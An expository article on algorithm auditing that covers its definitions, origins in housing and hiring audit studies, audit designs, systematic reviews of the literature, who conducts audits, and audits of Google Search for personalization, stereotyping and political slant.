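# Algorithm auditing: what the research field studies and how audits of platforms, prices and bias differ

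## What an algorithm audit is and how one is built

Algorithm auditing is a way of studying computer systems that rank, recommend, price or score things, to find out whether they do harm. Researchers send inputs to a working system, such as a search engine or a face-recognition service, record the outputs, and look for patterns that a single user could not see. Most of these researchers are outsiders who cannot read the company's code or data, and the company has usually not agreed to the study. The method grew out of mid-twentieth-century tests for racial discrimination by landlords and employers, and it got its current name and form in the 2010s.

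In *Problematic Machine Behavior*, a review of the field, Bandy (2021) defined an algorithm audit as "an empirical study investigating a public algorithmic system for potential problematic behavior". "Empirical" excludes opinion papers. "Public" means that the system is in use, either commercially or by a body such as a court, school or police force, so a simulation of an imaginary recommender does not qualify. The problematic behavior need only be "potential", so a study that looks for harm and finds none is still an audit. The "system" includes both the software and the people around it.

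Bandy sorts problematic behavior into four kinds. Discrimination means treating or affecting groups of people differently, for example by race or age. Distortion means presenting media in a way that misrepresents or hides reality, as a politically slanted news ranking would. Exploitation is the improper use of personal information or of other people's content, and misjudgement is a wrong prediction or label. Urman, Makhortykh and Hannak (2024), in *WEIRD Audits?*, kept Bandy's definition but counted only systems that ordinary people can use directly, which leaves out face recognition run by the police. Outside such reviews, people use the term "algorithm audit" for almost any empirical study of an algorithm.

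Algorithm auditors typically work without the firm's consent or cooperation, as Danaé Metaxa, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out in an interview, Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026). They therefore have to infer from outputs what a financial auditor could look up in records the firm must hand over. In the EU, however, the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to undergo a yearly independent audit and give the auditor access to their systems, as Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues explain in *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (2025). They add that most published methods still assume an auditor outside the company.

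Metaxa gave the interview to introduce *Auditing AI* (2026), a short book that explains the field to non-specialists. A University of Michigan center commissioned it, according to the ESC Center's *Auditing AI Book Released*, and its eleven authors, several of whom wrote the founding papers on method, sign as the Marquand House Collective. One co-author, J. Nathan Matias, in *Book: Auditing AI*, describes the intended readers as leaders, lawyers, officials and journalists who need to know whether a piece of software does what they expect. Metaxa had in mind a lawyer whose firm was negotiating with a social media platform over biased content filters. The platform had told him that nobody could track improvement over time, and Metaxa could tell him that it was possible. HASTAC's *Auditing AI* (2026), an admiring review, describes chapters on the steps of an audit, on reading its results and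 on what to do afterwards. It also describes a case in which auditors checked a formula for ranking kidney patients for disparities by age, gender, geography and race. The book is also advocacy, with the stated aim, on the Berkman Klein Center's *Auditing AI* page, of convincing readers that AI systems need robust audits.

### The audit study in housing and hiring

In the 1940s, activists in the United States began visiting housing providers to see whether they treated non-white applicants equally, according to *AI Auditing*, a set of university lecture slides by Head and Metaxa. Civil rights had no statutory protection yet, so campaigners used evidence of discrimination to persuade people, according to Vecchione, Barocas and Levy in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021). After civil rights laws took effect in the 1960s, the same kind of test helped to enforce them. In the 1970s,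 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits across the country, which found widespread discrimination against Black renters and buyers and influenced federal policy. Social scientists call this method an audit study.

Those audits used pairs of testers, one Black and one white, matched as closely as possible on traits such as age and appearance. Both testers asked about the same apartment and recorded how the agent treated them. If agents kept offering the white tester more, race was the likely reason, but not certainly, because two people always differ in other ways too. One may be more charming, for example. A tester who expects a refusal may also help bring it about, and no design can hide from testers which group they represent.

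Correspondence tests use written applications instead of in-person testers. The researcher writes résumés with equal schooling and experience, randomly assigns them names such as "Emily" or "Lakisha", and counts the callbacks from real employers. Random assignment means that any remaining differences in quality between the résumés even out over many applications. In the best-known test of this kind, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered about 1,300 newspaper job ads in Boston and Chicago, sending four résumés to each employer. Applicants with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback than those with Black-sounding names, according to Head and Metaxa.

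Even this design has weak points. A name may signal social class as well as race, and callbacks don't show who is eventually hired. Vecchione and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 100 hiring audits, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer, although substantial further discrimination occurs after the callback. They call this a "thin slice" view of the process. Algorithm audits have the same problem. An audit of a risk score, for example, does not capture what a judge does after reading it.

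Head and Metaxa count a study as an algorithm audit only if the software itself does the sorting. A correspondence test run on a website may not meet that definition. Benjamin Edelman, Michael Luca and Dan Svirsky sent rental requests to Airbnb hosts and found in 2017 that the hosts were 16% less likely to accept a guest with a Black-sounding name. Their study was not an algorithm audit, because the hosts made the decisions and the platform's software only carried the messages.

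### SABRE, and why auditors choose a single target

*Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014), which proposed the algorithm audit as a program of research, opens with SABRE, the booking system American Airlines launched in 1960. By the mid-1970s, travel agents across the country were using SABRE terminals to book seats on American and its rivals. Employees at American noticed that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen even when it was not the best match. A group inside the company then practised what it called "screen science", choosing ranking criteria, such as connecting points, that favoured American's flights. The manipulation grew cruder until the top result was often an American flight that took much longer and cost more than the alternatives.

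Competing airlines compiled data on these patterns in SABRE's search results, work that Metaxa counts among the earliest known AI audits. The US Civil Aeronautics Board and the Department of Justice opened investigations. Robert Crandall, American's president, did not deny the bias and testified that the preferential display of American's flights was "the competitive raison d'etre" for building the system. In 1984 the Board ordered operators of reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked.

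Nobody in the SABRE affair randomized anything, so it was a much weaker experiment than the résumé studies. But like later algorithm audits, it had a single, publicly known suspect. The housing audits of the 1970s tested many landlords to estimate how common discrimination was, so the result did not depend on any one landlord. Sandvig and colleagues explain that this approach does not work for platforms. An applicant can send much the same résumé to any employer, but every platform has its own interface and its own rules for opening an account, so an auditor has to build software for each one. There is also hardly a population to sample. They put Google's share of web search as high as 98% in some countries, so a survey of "all search engine providers" would make little sense. An algorithm audit is therefore closer to investigative reporting or a prosecution than to a representative survey,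 and they expected powerful companies to resist it.

An algorithm audit supports a claim about one company's system during the test period, whereas a good housing audit supports a claim about landlords in general. Companies change their algorithms constantly, often without announcing it. Urman and colleagues also note that an identical algorithm will return different results in another language or country because it has different content to choose from.

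### Five designs and two later additions

Sandvig and colleagues described five designs. What separates them, for anyone who wants to know about cause, is how much the researcher controls.

In a **code audit** the researcher obtains the source code and reads it. Sandvig and colleagues thought this design unlikely to work. Companies treat their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers. Even Reddit, which had opened most of its code, kept back the part that protects its voting system from bots. Researchers also may not learn much from reading the code, because harm more often arises from the code and the data together than from a line that checks a person's race and then discriminates. When Reddit's ranking formula was public, expert programmers still disagreed about what it did, and some ended up feeding it data to see what came out. A code audit can establish which inputs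 enter a calculation and how the program combines them, but somebody has to run the program to find out what it does to its users.

A **noninvasive user audit** collects information about people's ordinary use of a platform, by asking them or by having them share their searches and results. Its strength is that it documents what real people see. But because the researcher changes nothing, the audit leaves rival explanations open. If poorer users get worse search results, the reason could be their income, their neighborhoods, their phones or the words they type. People may also misremember what they did. Sandvig and colleagues mention surveys in which self-reports were wrong up to half the time when researchers compared them with measured behavior. Automatic recording avoids the memory problem, but the researcher still lacks control over the other factors. The news organization The Markup,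 for instance, had a panel of people install a custom browser that tracked data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts.

In a **scraping audit**, a script sends repeated queries and saves the results, without pretending to be any particular user. A journalist at *The Atlantic* requested Netflix pages this way and counted 76,897 micro-genres of film. Sandvig and colleagues judge scraping to be as weak as the user survey for establishing cause, because it involves no randomization or manipulation. That is fair for a plain crawl but too harsh when a script sends the same query twice with one word changed, because a consistent difference in the results then comes from that word. Scraping cannot show how results depend on who is asking. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2021), a British research body, lists the API audit separately. In an API audit, the script uses an application programming interface,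 a data connection that the platform offers. This is easier to automate, but the platform controls what information comes through.

The **sock-puppet audit** applies the correspondence test to software. Researchers create accounts that imitate users, make them identical except for one trait or habit, and compare what each account receives. Because the researchers assigned the trait, they can attribute a difference to it if the difference exceeds ordinary fluctuation. They can also study subjects that volunteers hesitate to discuss, such as HIV status or poverty. Scripted accounts are less realistic than real ones because they lack years of genuine browsing. The audit shows how the system would treat such a profile, but it doesn't measure how many people have one. Sandvig and colleagues doubted that sock puppets would be practical, given the legal risk of fake accounts, but many researchers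 have used them since.

Sandvig and colleagues preferred the **crowdsourced audit**, which replaces computer programs with human testers, either volunteers or people paid through a marketplace such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. How much it can show about cause depends on the testers' instructions. If researchers tell each tester what to search for and which persona to adopt, they keep much of the control of an experiment. If testers use their own accounts, the data are more realistic, but testers differ in age, location and past clicks all at once, so the audit can measure how much results vary between people but can't easily explain why. Panigutti and colleagues treat hired testers and people who donate their data as closely related sources, and "crowdsourced audit" now commonly covers both, including most of what Sandvig and colleagues called noninvasive audits.

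Later work added the **repurposing audit**, in which researchers use a platform's customer tools for research. They might buy two job ads that differ only in the picture, choose the same target audience for both, and check the platform's statistics to see who saw each one. Because the researchers control the ads, they can attribute a difference between the two audiences to the picture. How the picture led to that difference is harder to determine, since other advertisers' bids and users' clicks affect delivery along with the platform's predictions. Bandy called this a "carrier puppet" audit, because real people see the ads and the test may carry effects over to them. Urman and colleagues found the name confusing and proposed "repurposing", because the researchers do the work themselves and no puppet is involved.

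A **benchmark audit** runs a fixed set of labelled examples through a system and compares error rates between groups. The Gender Shades study of commercial face analysis is the model for this kind of audit. Bandy's review has no category for benchmark audits. It classifies Gender Shades as scraping and a follow-up with much the same design as a carrier puppet audit, which suggests that its older list of categories did not fit the method. A benchmark audit measures the accuracy gap on its test set precisely, and others can repeat the measurement, but it is less able to explain the gap. A researcher can change only the name on a résumé but cannot change only the skin color of a person in a photograph, so lighting, pose or image quality may also differ between the groups.

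All seven designs examine only the system's output. *Sociotechnical Audits* (2023) proposes also studying users by exposing them to different algorithmic behavior and measuring how their attitudes and actions change.

### Baselines and noise

Every audit needs a baseline to compare its results against. Bandy lists four ingredients of a successful audit: a public system, a specific suspicion, a convincing baseline and a metric. The baseline depends on the suspicion, so to judge whether image search under-represents women in some occupation, researchers have compared the pictures with official employment statistics. Panigutti and colleagues advise auditors to specify the outcome, the factor they will vary and the confounding variables when planning the experiment. Auditors also have good reason to choose the metric early. Bandy warns that an auditor who tries enough metrics will almost always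 find one that looks like bias, and that a company can find one that looks like fairness in the same way.

Audits that compare accounts first need a baseline for noise, because two people who type the same words into a search engine may get different pages for reasons unrelated to who they are. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017) lists the usual reasons. The search company updates its index between searches, stores slightly different copies of the index in different data centers, tailors results to the location of the internet connection, and runs experiments that alter the pages some users receive. One search can also affect the results of the next. After a search for "hawaii", a search from Boston for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters also returned its Hawaiian stores. An auditor can reduce these effects by running all accounts at the same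 moment from the same place and by pausing between queries. The auditor can then measure the remaining noise by running two identical accounts and comparing their results.

Take an invented example. An auditor suspects that a search engine treats users differently according to the gender in their profile. She sets up accounts A and B as exact twins, and account C, which differs from them only in stated gender. Each account sends the same 100 queries at the same time and receives ten results per query, 1,000 in all. A and B differ on 120 results, or 12%. A and C differ on 150, or 15%. Without the twin she would have reported that gender changes 15% of results. With it, her estimate is

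15% − 12% = 3 percentage points,

a fifth of the naive figure.

Subtracting 12% from 15% slightly understates gender's effect, because noise and gender can both change the same result, which is then counted only once. If the two act independently and gender alone changes a share *t* of results, then 1 − (1 − 0.12)(1 − *t*) = 0.15, so *t* is about 3.4%. Few auditors need this correction when the noise is modest.

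Sampling error is the greater worry. If each of the 1,000 results were an independent draw, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be about 1.5 points, and a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 0 to 6, which is weak evidence of any difference. With 10,000 results per account, the interval shrinks to about 2 to 4 points. Both intervals are too narrow, because results on the same page are not independent, since a single new item at the top pushes all the others down. A careful auditor therefore treats the whole query as the unit of analysis and runs several sets of twin accounts in case one account is unusual.

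## What the audit literature covers and who produces it

Two systematic reviews, one by Bandy and one by Urman and colleagues, count what researchers have studied with these designs. In a systematic review, researchers set their search terms in advance, run them on a database and record which papers they reject and why, so that others can check the count. Both reviews used English-language searches of Scopus, a large database of academic publications.

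Bandy searched for papers that used phrases such as "algorithmic bias" in the title, abstract or keywords, mentioned algorithm audits anywhere in the text, or cited one of three influential works, including the 2014 proposal by Sandvig and colleagues. He screened 503 records, rejected 416 on title and abstract, and added 36 papers he found in other ways, such as through citations in papers he was reading. He then dropped 61 of the resulting 123. Sixteen were about theory or methods, 13 dealt with systems not in public use, 12 examined something other than the algorithm, 9 studied users, 5 traced how a system had been developed, and he could not obtain the other 6. The remaining 62 date from 2012 to partway through 2020. Many of the papers he added by hand appeared in 2015 or earlier, so the database search alone would have missed much of the field's early work, probably because early authors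 did not yet call their work auditing.

Urman and colleagues widened Bandy's query and covered publications up to the end of 2024. They screened 3,590 papers, read 280 in full and kept 176. They rejected 50 of the other 104 because ordinary people cannot directly use the systems studied. They also searched in Mandarin and five European languages other than English, found no empirical audits, and concluded that restricting the review to English had left out little relevant work.

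### The four categories of harmful behavior

Bandy assigned each study to one category by its main focus: 29 to distortion, 21 to discrimination, 7 to misjudgement and 5 to exploitation.

Discrimination takes two forms. An algorithm can distribute opportunities unequally, for instance by showing a job ad to fewer women than men, or it can portray a group badly, for instance by returning sexualized results for a search about Black girls. Distortion includes political slant, but a search engine also distorts if it draws most of its news from a handful of outlets, spreads false information, or personalizes results so heavily that people see only what they already agree with. Exploitation includes an ad system inferring someone's religion without consent and a search engine relying on the unpaid work of Wikipedia's volunteers.

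Misjudgement is a catch-all category for wrong predictions whose further consequences the researchers did not study. The label therefore depends partly on what the researchers asked. A study of a court's risk score counts as misjudgement if it tests overall accuracy, but as discrimination if it compares errors between racial groups.

Bandy's reliability check shows how much judgement this sorting takes. A second coder sorted 12 of the studies using the first version of the scheme, and the two coders agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). After they revised the scheme, they agreed on all of another 12. The totals are good enough to show that distortion and discrimination dominate, but the difference between totals of 7 and 5 means very little.

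Distortion's lead has since grown, and in the later review it accounts for more than two-thirds of the audits in every year since 2018. Studies of information quality have been among the most common since 2017, and studies of harmful content have been frequent since 2020.

### The shift from prices to search and recommendation

| Subject | Bandy: 62 studies | Urman and colleagues: 176 studies |
|---|---|---|
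| Search | 25 (40%) | 78 (44%) |
| Recommendation | 8 (13%) | 55 (31%) |
| Advertising | 12 (19%) | 20 (11%) |
| Prices / e-commerce | 5 (8%) | 10 (6%) |
| Computer vision | 5 (8%) | outside scope |
| Criminal justice | 4 (6%) | outside scope |
| Generative AI | none | 13 (7%) |
| Other | 3 (5%) | 5 (3%) |

The right-hand column adds up to more than 176 because some studies cover two subjects.

Prices were once a central topic of algorithm audits. Bandy's review includes 11 studies from 2012 to 2016, of which four concerned prices, four search, two advertising and one online maps. Only one of its 51 later studies concerned prices. The e-commerce row in the later review overstates current interest in prices because it includes work on other questions, such as which sellers Amazon recommends. Researchers did not abandon prices, but the field grew mainly through work on other topics. Urman and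 colleagues found fewer than five audits a year before 2017 and more than 30 in both 2023 and 2024, with most of the growth in search and recommendation.

Audits concentrate on a few companies. Of the 176 studies, 67 examined Google Search, 31 YouTube, 16 Bing, 14 Twitter (now X), 13 Facebook, five TikTok and two Instagram. Ease of access probably explains much of this. About half of the studies (87) were plain scraping audits, which are easiest to do on a search engine that anyone can query without an account. Bandy likewise suspected that legal obstacles to scraping had held back work on social media. The number of audits of a platform is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it does.

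### How the boundary changes the count

Urman and colleagues counted only audits of publicly accessible platforms. This made sense because they wanted to know which countries and languages researchers neglect, and anyone with an internet connection can test a public platform. But the rule excludes some of the field's best-known work, including audits of face analysis and court risk scores. Computer vision and criminal justice account for nine of the 62 studies Bandy reviewed. If Urman and colleagues had included all 50 papers they rejected under the rule, their total would have risen from 176 to 226.

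Bandy found four code audits, but Urman and colleagues counted only one of them, a study of 59 open-source mobile news apps. Two of the others examined systems that ordinary people do not use, namely software for forensic DNA analysis in New York City and a risk assessment tool in Catalonia. LinkedIn's own staff wrote the remaining one, which Urman and colleagues reclassified as a study led by the platform. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) have since added a code audit of a major social media feed in *A Code-Level Audit of X*.

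Bandy's review included only academic papers, so its 62 studies also leave out journalism such as ProPublica's 2016 investigation of a criminal risk score. That investigation set off much of the academic debate about fairness, yet Bandy was surprised to find only one paper that audited risk assessment for discrimination.

Tests of language models are harder to count. Urman and colleagues think they probably missed many evaluations of generative AI, because the people who run them use terms other than "audit". Some reviewers would exclude such tests even if they found them. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, defined an audit as an independent assessment of a specific target that aims, explicitly or implicitly, to hold someone accountable. They searched the main archive of computational linguistics for titles containing words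 such as "bias" and "fairness" and kept only six papers. They still counted 341 studies from 2018 to 2022, nearly twice as many as Urman and colleagues found since 2012, because they included audits of datasets, studies of the communities an algorithm affects, and papers about auditing itself.

There is no agreed count of algorithm audits. The reviews all show that the field is growing, and the two that tabulated platforms both show that audits concentrate on Google.

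### Countries, languages and groups

The literature is heavily American. Urman and colleagues found US data in 100 of the 176 studies, against 24 for Germany, 10 for the UK and 5 for Brazil. Another 44 studies mixed countries without singling any out. English was a named language of study in 132, or about three-quarters, although only about half of online content is in English. Five studies used Mandarin and none used Hindi, which has about 600 million speakers. A rare exception is a 2024 study of YouTube in Amharic by Hellina Nigatu and Inioluwa Deborah Raji. Its title quotes a user who searched for a religious song and got sexual content.

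Authors' locations explain only part of the skew. Researchers at US institutions contributed to 96 of the 176 studies, so their focus on US results is unsurprising. But none of the studies focused on Switzerland, although researchers there contributed to 15, and seven examined Russia with no authors based there.

Auditors also tend to simplify the groups they compare. Forty-six of the studies considered a group trait. Of the 38 that considered gender, 32 treated it as two categories and 12 looked at gender alone. Of the 17 that considered race, five reduced it to white and non-white or white and Black, and 11 used only US data. Seventeen studies considered age, three considered religion and three considered sexuality.

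Auditors have practical reasons for comparing broad groups. An auditor who uses first names to signal identity can hardly signal that someone is non-binary, and small groups yield small samples. But averages over broad groups can hide the worst results. In face analysis, error rates were highest for darker-skinned women, which a comparison by gender alone or skin color alone would not have shown.

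### Academics, journalists and campaigners

Auditing began among computer scientists, and many of its central papers appear at computing conferences. The best-known of these conferences are FAccT, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and CSCW, on how people work together through computers. Communication scholars publish audits, mostly of news and political information, in journals such as *Digital Journalism* and *Information, Communication & Society*. Economists and marketing researchers publish in *Management Science*, sometimes with computer scientists as co-authors. Their share of the literature is hard to establish because Birhane and colleagues did not search economics or sociology venues, or general journals such as *Science*.

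Outside universities, newsrooms such as ProPublica and The Markup build their own tools to collect data. Consumer groups such as Consumer Reports investigate prices. Civil-society organizations such as the American Civil Liberties Union combine testing with public-records requests and lawsuits. Regulators can sometimes demand documents that nobody else can get. The law firm Foxglove works for people who say an algorithm has harmed them, while another firm, Luminos.Law, sells confidential advice to companies.

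Birhane and colleagues judged that journalists' audits had the greatest effect, with civil-society work close behind, and that the effects of academic audits were often unclear. Only 14% of the abstracts of academic audits of products, models and algorithms contained the word "accountability", and the researchers who conducted them rarely demanded specific changes. The comparison is not quite fair, because Birhane and colleagues gathered hundreds of academic papers, good and bad, but examined only two journalistic outlets, chosen for their prominence. A sample of ordinary newspaper investigations might look much less effective. Birhane and colleagues also note that an academic audit's influence tends to show only years later, as with the Gender Shades study of face analysis.

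The fullest survey of auditors is *Who Audits the Auditors?* by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022). They identified 438 people and 189 organizations involved in auditing or closely related work, and received 152 replies to their survey. Only 56 of the respondents had taken part in an audit. Most replies came from the US, the UK and the EU, with one auditor each from Africa, Asia and South America, so this evidence has much the same geographic bias as the audits. Only 7% of the auditors used a standardized framework and set of tools, while most built their own.

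*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogs 390 tools that people use, or could use, for audits. It also draws on interviews with 35 tool builders and auditors at 24 organizations, with backgrounds in engineering, law, journalism, advocacy, policy and academia. More recent work tries to involve people with no professional role in auditing. For *WeAudit* (2025), researchers had 45 ordinary users look for problems in generative AI over three weeks, then showed the users' reports to 10 industry practitioners.

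### Outside research, self-audits and paid audits

Costanza-Chock and colleagues call an audit first-party when the audited company's own staff conduct it, second-party when a contractor does, and third-party when the auditor has no contract with the company. Nearly all of the research in the two systematic reviews is third-party, but three of the 176 studies, though published academically, were experiments led by the platforms themselves (Alibaba, Twitter and LinkedIn).

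Self-auditors have the best access. The most detailed framework for their work is SMACTR, which Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 for use before a product's release. Bekavac and Mayer describe its five documented stages. In scoping, the auditors settle what the system is for and what harm it might do. In mapping, they identify the people who built it and the people it will affect. They then collect artifacts, such as design documents and records of the training data. In testing, they look for failures and rank the risks, and in reflection, they compare the results with the company's stated principles and plan remedies. An outsider cannot follow these steps because the steps depend on engineers answering questions and handing over files.

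In the survey, half of the third-party auditors and 58% of the second-party auditors reported lacking data or technical access they needed, but no first-party auditor did. Each group had at most 16 people, so these percentages are only rough. Third-party auditors were freer to publish their results. Half said they always did, while some first-party and second-party auditors often could not. Of 43 auditors whom the researchers asked for a link to their work, four supplied audit results. Inside knowledge also does not give auditors control over the product. Across all types, 80% had recommended changes that were never made.

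Paid audits are a growing business. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) lists the "big four" accounting firms and specialists among the suppliers, and *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes how traditional auditors, standards bodies and venture capital are shaping the market. Clients usually choose and pay their auditors and decide what they may examine. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) points to other industries, where such ties have compromised auditors and clients have used nondisclosure agreements to keep bad findings secret.

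The hiring software company HireVue commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA, and critics then accused HireVue of misrepresenting the findings and restricting access to the report. Its competitor pymetrics let academics publish a full account of their audit, but many researchers objected in an open letter when pymetrics marketed the work as a "third-party audit", because the company had funded it and several employees were co-authors.

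A paid audit may also have a narrower scope than a researcher would choose. New York City requires yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, and *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) cites studies showing that an audit can satisfy that law without fully assessing bias. EU law also relies on auditors hired by the platforms. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, treats outside research as an independent check on the auditors' reports, but acknowledges that such research is often hard to reproduce and quickly goes out of date.

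## Google Search: personalization, stereotypes and political slant

Nearly half of all published algorithm audits examine search engines, and most of those examine Google. Auditors choose them partly because they are easy to access and influential. Hannák and colleagues put Google's traffic in 2012 at 17 billion queries a month from the United States alone, and they cite eye-tracking studies in which users rarely scrolled down to the lower results. According to Bandy, many auditors also cite a large experiment on voting. The experimenters slanted a search engine's rankings toward one candidate, and the number of people who said they would vote for that candidate rose by 39%. The experiment did not test whether real search engines favor any candidate.

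Auditors of Google have mostly asked whether different people see different results, and whether those results stereotype some groups or favor a political side.

### Personalization

In a 2011 book, the activist Eli Pariser gave the name "filter bubble" to the worry that a personalized search algorithm learns what a person likes and stops showing them anything else. He described people who searched for "Tahrir Square" during the Egyptian revolution, some of whom got news of the protests while others got links to travel agencies. An anecdote like this cannot separate personalization from the ordinary noise in search results. Hannák and colleagues set out to do so in an audit of Google, which they published in 2013 and later extended to Bing and to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises not to track its users. They took all their measurements in the fall of 2012 and the spring of 2013.

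The researchers first paid 200 Americans $2 each through Mechanical Turk to route their browsers through a server that the researchers controlled. A web page then ran 80 searches automatically on each person's computer while the person was logged in to Google. For each search, the server sent Google the same query at the same moment from two new control accounts with almost no history. The researchers measured the difference between the user's results and a control's, then subtracted the difference between the two controls, which served as the noise baseline.

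Personalization averaged 11.7 percentage points across the positions on a Google results page, or a little more than one result per page. It averaged 15.8 points for 100 Bing users. The top results changed least on both engines.

The most personalized Google queries were mainly shop names, such as "gap" and "home depot", although "greece" and "human rights" also made the top ten. Results for medical definitions such as "what is gout" hardly varied. When the researchers read the most personalized pages, they found that most of the differences on Google came from location, because people who searched for a chain got their local branches. All the queries came from the same internet address, so Google must have located the users in some other way, presumably from their accounts.

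Real users differ in too many ways to show which trait matters, so the researchers next created their own accounts. For each trait, they made one account per value, plus a duplicate to measure noise. The gender test, for example, used a male account, an "other" account and two female ones. Every account ran the same 120 queries daily for 30 days, with 11 minutes between queries because one Google search could affect the next for about 10 minutes.

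Only logging in and location measurably changed Google's search results. Gender, age, browser and operating system had no effect above the noise. Logged-in users saw the same results in a different order, with about two out of place compared with a user who had no cookies. Searching from another state replaced, on average, no more than one result in ten.

To the researchers' surprise, history had no effect either. Some accounts spent the month searching for, clicking on or visiting sites popular with a particular group, such as people earning more than $150,000 a year, and still got the same results as accounts with no history. In the most direct test, ten accounts each favored one news site. For example, one searched for news 24 times a day and clicked on Fox News whenever it appeared in the top ten. After a month, the favored sites ranked no higher for these accounts than for one that never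 clicked on anything.

This is good evidence that Google in 2012 did not quickly narrow people's results to match what they had clicked. It is weaker evidence about people who have used Google for years, because a month of scripted clicking does not closely reproduce a long personal history. The researchers also stress that they could detect personalization but could not prove its absence. Their figure of 11.7 points is a lower bound, partly because their server could handle only unencrypted searches, for which Google turned off some kinds of personalization. They also counted differences in links without checking whether the linked pages contained different information.

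Later audits of political searches mostly agree. *Personalization of Web Search During the 2020 US Elections* (2022) found that the partisanship of a user's location mattered more than the partisanship of their search and browsing history. According to *Algorithmic Misjudgement in Google Search Results* (2024), Daniel Trielli and Nicholas Diakopoulos found that people on the left and right type different political queries but receive highly similar results, which they called a "mainstreaming effect". However, Robertson, Lazer and Wilson (2018), in *Auditing the Personalization and Composition of Politically-Related Search Engine Results*, did find some personalization, which varied significantly with the type of query, the date and the characteristics of the user.

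### Stereotypes and the choice of a baseline

Search results can cause harm even when everyone sees the same ones. In an audit published in 2013, Safiya Noble, a scholar of information and media, searched Google for "black girls" and examined the first ten results. According to Bandy, five were sexualized or pornographic, and only three were blogs about the social or cultural life of Black women and girls. Noble developed the argument in a book, *Algorithms of Oppression*.

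This was a very simple audit, with one query and a count. The count does not explain why those pages ranked so high, which could be due to what people clicked on, who linked to whom, or how hard pornography sites worked to be found. It also does not show how other groups fared. But Noble's complaint did not depend on either point. She judged the results by the norm that a girl who searches for girls like herself should not get pornography. By that standard, five such results in ten is a bad outcome even if other groups fared equally badly.

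In 2015, Matthew Kay and colleagues searched Google Images for occupations such as "doctor" and "nurse" and compared the share of women in the pictures with a statistical baseline, the share of women in each job according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Bandy reports that the pictures under-represented women and exaggerated gender stereotypes. Both effects reduce the number of women shown in mostly male occupations, but they work against each other in mostly female ones, where exaggerating the stereotype would add women. The two findings are therefore separate, although both can hold on average across many occupations.

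The size of the gender bias in image results, and sometimes its direction, depends on the standard used to measure it. Suppose that women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation and appear in 20% of the pictures. Their share of the pictures is 10 points below their share of the workforce and 30 points below parity, meaning equal numbers of women and men. Raising the figure to 30% would match the workforce but leave the results 20 points short of parity, while raising it to 50% would reach parity but overstate women's share of the jobs by 20 points. No set of pictures can meet both standards unless the occupation has equal numbers of women and men. In an occupation that is 90% female, for example, parity would mean replacing nearly half of the women on a page that matched the workforce with men.

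The case for matching the workforce is that people use a search engine to find out about the world, so its pictures should be accurate. The case for parity is that pictures also shape what people expect. If employers have kept women out of a profession, accurate results will show mostly men to girls who look it up. But parity can hide that exclusion from people who want to know about it. It is also hard to extend to race, because equal numbers from every group would look nothing like the population of most countries. An auditor who uses the workforce standard must still choose which workforce to match, and American figures are a poor guide to what users in other countries should see.

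Kay and colleagues warned that exaggerated results could strengthen people's belief that men and women do different jobs, but they measured accuracy, not influence. They found that Google's pictures were more stereotyped than the American labor market. Matching the labor market is a modest standard, which makes the failure harder to excuse. The finding does not establish that the ranking algorithm was at fault. To test that, an auditor would need a different baseline, the pictures available on the web. If photographers and stock agencies mostly depict male doctors, a neutral ranking would pass the imbalance on. The choice of baseline has more direct consequences in résumé search engines, which rank the job candidates themselves.

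### Scoring political slant by audience

To find out whether a page of results leans left or right, an auditor needs a score for the websites on it. Human ratings invite arguments about the raters' own politics. Robertson, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Auditing Partisan Audience Bias within Google Search*, scored websites by their audience instead, using a large panel of Twitter users whom they could identify as registered Democrats or Republicans. The score can be written as

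score = (*r* − *d*) / (*r* + *d*),

where *r* is the proportion of the panel's Republicans who shared links to the site and *d* is the proportion of its Democrats. If 2% of Republicans and 1% of Democrats shared a site, it scores (2 − 1) / (2 + 1), or about 0.33. A site that only Democrats shared scores −1 and one that only Republicans shared scores 1. In this system *The New York Times* scores −0.26, Fox News 0.61 and Breitbart 0.74.

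The method is inexpensive, covers thousands of sites and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the journalism. But it measures who shares a site, not what the site publishes. A Democrat who posts a Breitbart story to mock it makes Breitbart look slightly less Republican. The method also gives every article on a site the same score. A score of zero means that equal proportions of the two parties shared the site, not that the site is neutral. Mainstream national news outlets tend to score slightly below zero, so a page full of them will appear to lean left even if the search engine has no political bias.

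Shortly after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017, Robertson and his co-authors recruited 187 people to answer a survey and install a browser extension that saved the results pages Google returned on their computers. They found little evidence of a filter bubble. The political lean of the results varied with the query and the part of the page, such as the boxes in which Google displays a direct answer. Results near the bottom of the page leaned further left than those near the top. The researchers also averaged the lean of each page's results in two ways, first counting all results equally and then giving more weight to higher positions, where users look and click most. The weighted average was further to the right, so Google's ranking had shifted the page slightly rightward.

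The same audit found that news items leaned slightly left, according to Bandy. The two findings are compatible. For example, a hypothetical page could have five results that score 0, −0.05, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.25 from top to bottom, where negative scores lean left. The plain average is −0.12, but with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which count higher results more, the average is about −0.08. The ranking moves the page to the right because the results that lean furthest left are at the bottom, even though no result is right of zero. Google could produce this effect without promoting any conservative site. Neither finding supports an accusation that Google favors either party, since the first treats zero as neutral and the second describes a small shift that could have many causes.

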